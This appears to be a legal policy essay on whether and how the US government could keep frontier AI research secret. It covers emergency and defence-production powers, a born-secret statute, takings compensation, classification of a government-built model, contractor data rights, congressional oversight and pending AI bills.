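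In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied partly on the major questions doctrine and wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies. The law firm Dorsey points out that this part of the opinion is not binding. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

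The tariff decision does not rule out every use of the emergency law against an AI company. The law does not mention tariffs, but it expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports of property in which a foreigner has an interest. An order against selling model weights to a foreign buyer would fit those words much better than a tariff did, although the exemption for informational materials might protect the sale. The law would be a poor basis for stopping an American from giving a paper to other Americans.

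The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not seem to help either. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers, prevent hoarding of scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and nobody had challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher argue that the act is meant to secure supplies, not suppress them. AI model weights are not scarce in the usual sense, since anyone who has a copy can make another.

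They conclude that no agency has authority to classify private AI research or to require licenses for releasing models in general. Export controls are an exception for dealings with foreigners.

A new statute would create its own delays. Before issuing a major rule, an agency normally sends a draft to the White House for a review of up to 90 days, invites public comments for a month or two, answers them and submits the final text for another review. It may also need more than 200 days to get approval for a form that asks companies for information. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this, because models change faster than the rules could. But researchers also learn from public rulemaking what the law forbids, so an agency that changed its standards every few months without notice would be more vulnerable to a claim that they are too vague.

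### A born-secret law for AI

Mark and Scher also consider a law that would classify sensitive AI research wherever it took place, including in universities. They use the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. In its strictest form, the law would make a defined class of AI research born secret.

Such a law would solve the problem of authority and let the government act before publication, which matters if a discovery could do great harm and nobody can take it back once it is published. A judge might give weight to Congress's considered decision that a narrow class of research was dangerous. But Congress cannot exempt a law from the First Amendment, and only Judge Warren's preliminary ruling supports enforcing the nuclear rule against a publisher.

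AI is also a much broader subject than nuclear weapons and energy. A definition of AI secrets that included "all data" on training powerful models would cover statistics, chip design and methods for processing language. The same research also produces tools that doctors and translators use. A narrower definition might cover only techniques that give a model a particular dangerous ability, but researchers often do not know what abilities a technique will produce until they try it.

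When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government and its contractors already controlled nearly all American work on the bomb. The act also let the government own the nuclear material. AI research began largely outside government secrecy, in universities and private companies, and private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Mark and Scher compare chips to nuclear material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. But companies and individuals around the world own chips, and Mark and Scher concede that AI development faces much lower physical barriers than a nuclear weapons programme. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons does, since governments can limit those by restricting access to uranium and plutonium.

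Existing public knowledge is another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Commission started with a store of wartime secrets, but an AI agency would start with published papers, textbooks and models that anyone can download. It would have to exempt all of these from the start and then explain how a small improvement on a public method could be secret. Foreign laboratories could keep publishing their own improvements, and a judge would ask what silencing Americans achieved if readers could get the same technique from a paper published abroad.

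Mark and Scher seem to recognise some of these problems, since they advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans on research and to concentrate on direct, immediate and irreparable threats. A law would have a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge if a senior official had to identify each secret in writing, as the Energy Department did for SILEX, then tell the researcher and quickly defend the decision in court. But AI research would then be secret only after an official decision, not from the moment it was created, and officials cannot make that decision about work they have never seen. To find such work, they would have to require researchers to submit papers before publication, which would amount to a licensing scheme for science.

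### Compensation for lost trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that a company might claim compensation if the government stopped it from releasing a model, but they leave the question to others.

Trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could publish its pesticide data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. The government owed nothing for later submissions, because Monsanto knew by then how the agency could use them. Congress could similarly reduce the compensation owed under an AI law by telling companies the terms before they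 applied for a licence.

A secrecy rule affects a company differently, because the rule keeps the technique from the company's rivals. An AI company that could still use its secret method and sell access to the resulting model might lose very little, since it probably never intended to publish the method. It would lose much more if the rule stopped it from selling the model or letting its foreign engineers work on it.

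The government might not have to compensate a company that it forbids to release its technology. Courts usually consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused compensation to traders who could no longer sell old artefacts containing eagle feathers, partly because they could still keep and display them. In 1992 it held that a landowner who loses all economic use of land is normally entitled to payment, but it warned that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. Given that warning, an AI company would probably struggle to win compensation if the government merely forbade it to release its weights.

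The company's claim would be stronger if the government demanded a copy of the weights and used it, or gave the training method to a contractor. That would resemble Monsanto's complaint. Congress set a precedent for payment in the first Atomic Energy Act, when it revoked patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and promised their owners just compensation.

The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. Inventors under patent secrecy orders have struggled to prove what they would have earned, and a company with an unreleased model would have the same problem on a larger scale. It could point to its training costs and sales of earlier models, but the government would argue that a rival might have overtaken the new model within months. A researcher who had planned to give a discovery away might have no financial loss to claim.

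## Applying the existing law to a government-built frontier model

Suppose a federal laboratory trains a model stronger than any private one, and the president wants to keep it from industry and the public. He could start under existing law. The government would own the model, so officials could classify it if they could describe how its release might damage national security. The First Amendment's limits on silencing outsiders would matter only if the model leaked or somebody else worked out how to build one. The outcome would also depend on whether the government had built the model itself, hired a contractor or taken it from a company.

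### What the government runs today

Federal agencies mostly use models that companies trained. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. By 28 August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). They planned to use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

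The transfer put a working copy of o3, a frontier model, inside a secure system, but it did not make the model a government secret. OpenAI had developed o3 itself and was selling access to the public. The laboratories could classify their own questions and the model's answers, along with any copy they trained further on secret data.

President Trump set the current policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, but lets them develop their own when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a model that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum also aims to close the "capability gap" between publicly available models and those available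 to national security staff, so the White House evidently thought its agencies were behind.

The memorandum orders a plan for high-security computing facilities and tells agencies to help "willing" companies protect their models from theft. Its public text gives no agency the power to make a private model secret. A classified annex was due by early September, and outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a plan to train a frontier model.

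The AI projects the government has made public are far from the government-built frontier model considered here. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes Chandler, a prototype that the weapons laboratories trained together. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data and shared only the weights, which software averaged and sent back for another round of training. Researchers are still working on ways to stop the model from memorising the data. This matters legally because if a model can reproduce a secret, its weights probably have to be classified too. Si Hammond, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said the agency would need "an enduring capability" to train models on classified data.

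The Energy Department's plans for science favour openness over secrecy. In August the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies and researchers to contribute to a series of models whose weights anyone will be able to download. Reflection AI, a company that supports open models, is also supplying the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The department's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes other tools, including agents that run on American companies' best models.

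### The model part by part

The table assumes that federal employees built the model and that officials have classified everything about it that the rules allow. A "strong" tool is one the government can usually enforce, a "moderate" tool has a serious gap, and a "weak" tool would probably fail.

| Part | Staff and contractors | Records requesters | Foreign nationals | Publishers of a leak | American firms that rediscover the technique | Congress |
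|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secrecy agreements and criminal law: strong | Exemption 1: strong | Clearance rules and Espionage Act: strong in the United States, weak abroad | Prosecution or injunction: moderate, but untested | No tool. The firm's own model has different weights | Restricted briefings: moderate |
| Techniques | Secrecy agreements and criminal law: moderate, because people remember | Exemption 1: strong | Espionage Act: moderate against theft. No tool against discovery abroad | Prosecution or injunction: weak | Request or contract offer: weak | Restricted briefings: moderate |
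| Test results | Secrecy agreements and criminal law: strong | Exemption 1: strong | Espionage Act: moderate | Prosecution: weak | No tool against the firm's own tests | Restricted briefings: weak, because committees will ask whether the model works |
| Outputs | Classification markings: moderate, because staff must judge each answer | Exemption 1: moderate, because many answers will be harmless | Export controls and Espionage Act: moderate | Prosecution: weak. Injunction for nuclear weapons data: moderate | Atomic Energy Act for nuclear data: weak. Otherwise no tool | Restricted briefings: weak |
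| Existence | Secrecy agreements: moderate, because hiring and construction give clues | Refusal to confirm or deny: strong until officials acknowledge the model | Espionage Act: weak | Prosecution: weak | No tool | Restricted notification: weak |

The laboratory would start by writing a classification guide. Most of the model would rest on published methods, so the guide would have to list the few steps that were new, and that list would be one of the laboratory's most valuable documents.

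Secrecy about the model would not cover all the related paperwork. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a records lawsuit by *The Intercept* revealed that the Pentagon had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Purchase orders for chips or electricity could also reveal a secret training run, unless officials classified the orders too.

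### Staff who leave and copies that leak

An engineer who leaves the laboratory after two years is not allowed to take files, but she knows which training method worked and which expensive attempts failed. Her secrecy agreement covers that knowledge but does not stop her from joining an AI company and using the general skills she gained. The distinction between skills and secrets becomes difficult to apply when her new colleagues propose an experiment that she knows will fail, because even her lack of enthusiasm could save them months of work.

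If an employee leaves the laboratory for a company that finds the laboratory's method soon afterwards, the government has to show that she passed it on. Every other company would learn from a public trial that the method works. The government could sue for her profits, as it did with Frank Snepp, but a salary is harder to trace to a secret than book royalties are.

The laboratory could limit the damage by letting each team see only its own part of the work, as the Manhattan Project did, but researchers work more slowly when they cannot compare notes. NSPM-11 also encourages movement between government and industry, and it tells agencies to set up a reserve of outside AI experts. The government can bind these experts with secrecy agreements, but they will go back to companies that are trying to solve the same problems.

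A leak of the weights would be easier to prove. Prosecutors could charge an insider who posted the file with violating the Espionage Act and perhaps with stealing government property, as they did with Ellsberg. Removing the file from the internet would be harder. A company can send copyright notices, as Meta did after users spread the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. The government could not do this for a model built by its own employees, because federal employees' work has no copyright in the United States.

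### What Congress must know

The president could not lawfully hide the whole programme from Congress. If the Energy Secretary thought ordinary classification was too weak, he could create a special access programme, which limits a secret to a list of approved people. A 1999 statute requires NNSA to report on such programmes each year to the armed services and appropriations committees, and to give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. A similar law covers the Pentagon. In exceptional cases officials can leave details out of the reports and give those details only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

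If an intelligence agency ran the programme, the president would have to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The president may limit notice of a covert action, meaning a hidden attempt to influence events abroad, to eight congressional leaders. Training a model does not fit that definition, but using one to run a secret propaganda campaign might.

These reporting laws set no criminal penalty for officials who fail to report, so Congress's main way to enforce them is through its control of funding. Committees that discovered a hidden programme could refuse to fund its chips and electricity.

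Members of Congress do not need security clearances, and the Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest in the record. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a grand jury could not question him about the hearing, but that the protection did not cover his arrangement with a private press to publish the papers. A senator who read out a model's training recipe at a hearing would have the same protection. Few senators would want to do this, but the president could not use a secrecy agreement to stop one who had never signed it.

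### A contractor that keeps its know-how

Most staff at the weapons laboratories work for contractors, such as Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos. This makes little difference for a government-built model, because the Energy Department's usual contract gives the government ownership of technical data and software that laboratory staff first produce under it.

A commercial AI developer would probably get better terms. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses, the contractor normally keeps ownership and the government gets a licence whose breadth depends on who paid for the development.

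| Who paid | What the government may do | What the contractor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Use, change and share the material for any purpose | Ownership, and the right to use unclassified material elsewhere |
| Both | Use it freely inside the government and share it for government purposes. After a set period, normally five years, share it for any purpose | Ownership, and control of commercial use until the period ends |
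| The contractor | Use it inside the government, with narrow rights to share it | Ownership and almost all control over outside use |

These clauses cover recorded information, so they do not transfer what the contractor's engineers know. The contract must also list what the contractor has to deliver. An agency that ordered a finished model without its training code could run the model but might not be able to build the next one. Weights fit the standard definitions badly because nobody wrote them as a program or a technical report. A well-drafted contract would name weights explicitly and specify who may hold copies.

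Even the broadest government licence to use a method does not oblige the contractor to keep the method secret. To require secrecy, the agency needs a classified contract or, for unclassified work, a standard Pentagon clause that forbids contractors from releasing information about the contract without approval.

Suppose the company had developed an efficient training method with its own money before it signed the contract. Officials could classify the fact that the government's model used the method, and any improvement the company made under the contract, but not the original method, which the company could keep using in commercial products. The two sides might argue for years about whether the government or the company had paid for a particular improvement, so the company would be wise to keep separate teams and records.

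NSPM-11 does not close this gap. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. But a company that promises not to switch off the government's copy of a model can still sell the same model to others. The government can also change suppliers, but the former supplier keeps its methods and staff. The Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models on its classified systems, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

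A contractor, Arcee AI, is leading development of the Energy Department's first open science model. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) says that scientists at the national laboratories will contribute to the model. Because the department plans to publish the weights, it and Arcee have less to argue about. If the department had wanted to keep the model secret, it would have needed to settle in advance what Arcee could reuse.

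### Taking over a company's model

If a private company already had the strongest model, the president might try to take it, but that seems unlikely under the present administration's stated policy. When the White House announced an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

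The best-known tool is the Defense Production Act. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the three parts that survive:

- Title I, which gives defence orders priority, also appears to let the president allocate materials, services and facilities. No administration has used that second power since the end of the Cold War.
- Title III pays for industrial capacity through purchases, loans and subsidies.
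- Title VII, which covers demands for information, also protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved.

Congress last gave the act a long renewal in 2019, to September 2025, so any order now would depend on a later extension.

A Title I order could make a company serve the government first. But the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a company that sells only a model's answers could argue that it does not supply weights. Even if the government won that argument, the company would keep its own copy of the weights and could keep serving other customers. The same would be true of a purchase under Title III, unless the company agreed to exclusive terms. A demand for information would give officials reports on the model but would not stop the company from discussing it.

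The act once contained a power much closer to what the president would need. Title II let him requisition property for national defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president order articles for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. In the steel case of 1952, the government admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either law. Congress wrote the 1948 section for factories, and a judge might doubt that it covers an AI company's data centre.

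Compulsory purchase is the other possibility. The government would have to pay the owner and get permission from Congress. The general federal statute on compulsory purchase covers land and buildings, so the government could use it to acquire a data centre without gaining the right to the software inside. Another law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the consent of the owner, who can then sue for payment. That law does not cover trade secrets, so the president would probably need a new statute to take a company's weights and training methods.

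The government could owe very large compensation. During the Second World War the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and kept most of its workers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the harm to the laundry's customer base as well as for the use of its plant. An AI company that had to stop selling its best model would make a similar claim.

Even a complete purchase would leave knowledge in private hands. After buying the model, the government could classify it, and engineers who stayed would have to sign secrecy agreements. Engineers who resigned would have made no promise to the government about what they already knew. If the government bought the whole company, it could try to enforce the company's confidentiality agreements against them. But trade secret law allows independent discovery, and California, where several leading AI companies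 have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Customers would also still have the answers the model had already given them, which they could use to train another model.

The government would avoid much of this trouble if the company were willing to sell. For a price both sides accepted, the company could agree to delete its copies and stop using the method. Its former employees would still be free to work elsewhere.

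### When a rival finds the technique

Suppose the laboratory keeps its secret, but an American company finds the same training technique five months later. The company has used no government information and made no promise of secrecy. If it submits its model for voluntary review, government experts may recognise the technique, but they cannot tell the company so without disclosing the secret.

The officials would have only poor options. If they said nothing, the company might publish its discovery, but asking it to wait would reveal that the discovery was important. They could offer a no-cost contract like those the Atomic Energy Commission used, but the company could refuse. An export control letter would not stop the company from explaining the technique to Americans.

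LawAI considers a more drastic measure, in which the government would use Title I to direct scarce AI chips to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. Such an order could delay a rediscovery without censoring anyone, but LawAI thinks it would be unprecedented and is unlikely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its priority powers to get more masks and ventilators, not to hold back a technology. Officials would also have to guess which companies were close to the discovery without being able to describe it.

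If the company published its method, the laboratory's version would not automatically stop being secret. The laboratory's staff might have to avoid discussing a method that students were learning, as GCHQ's mathematicians did after Americans published public-key encryption. The weights could stay valuable for longer, because a rival that knew the method would still need the data, chips and time to train a model. But the government's lead would then depend on having trained its model first, and each new private model would reduce that lead.

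### The comparison with the bomb

The idea of building a powerful model in a secret federal laboratory comes largely from the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme for advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misleading policymakers.

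She cites two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a general capability that users can improve. A bomb does its damage directly, whereas a model may do harm later, when people misuse it. The head of a company also decides whether to release a model, while only the president can order a nuclear launch.

This objection is a good reason not to copy the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule for AI. It has less force against ordinary classification, which works much the same way for any file the government owns. But the comparison with the bomb also leaves out a drawback of secrecy. Hospitals and software companies had no use for a hydrogen bomb, but they might badly want a model that could design drugs or find flaws in their systems.

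Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility. A secret federal model would not solve that problem, because it would move the decision from a chief executive to a president, and fewer people would know there was a decision to make.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals to regulate frontier models. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors outlined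 it on 19 November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. It mentions no provision for classifying private research or forbidding researchers to discuss it. The bills therefore do not seem to give the government a new power to keep techniques secret, though blocking a release would keep a model's weights and answers from the public.

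That could help the president if a rival used the rediscovered technique to build a dangerous model. The Commerce Department could keep the model off the market, but it would presumably have to show that the model was dangerous, not merely that it resembled a government secret. The company's engineers could still publish a paper on the technique.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Such limits could delay a rediscovery. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

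Evaluators inside companies would also see trade secrets. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authority, but an evaluator who later joined the federal laboratory would still know the company's methods, just as an engineer who left the laboratory for industry would still know the government's.
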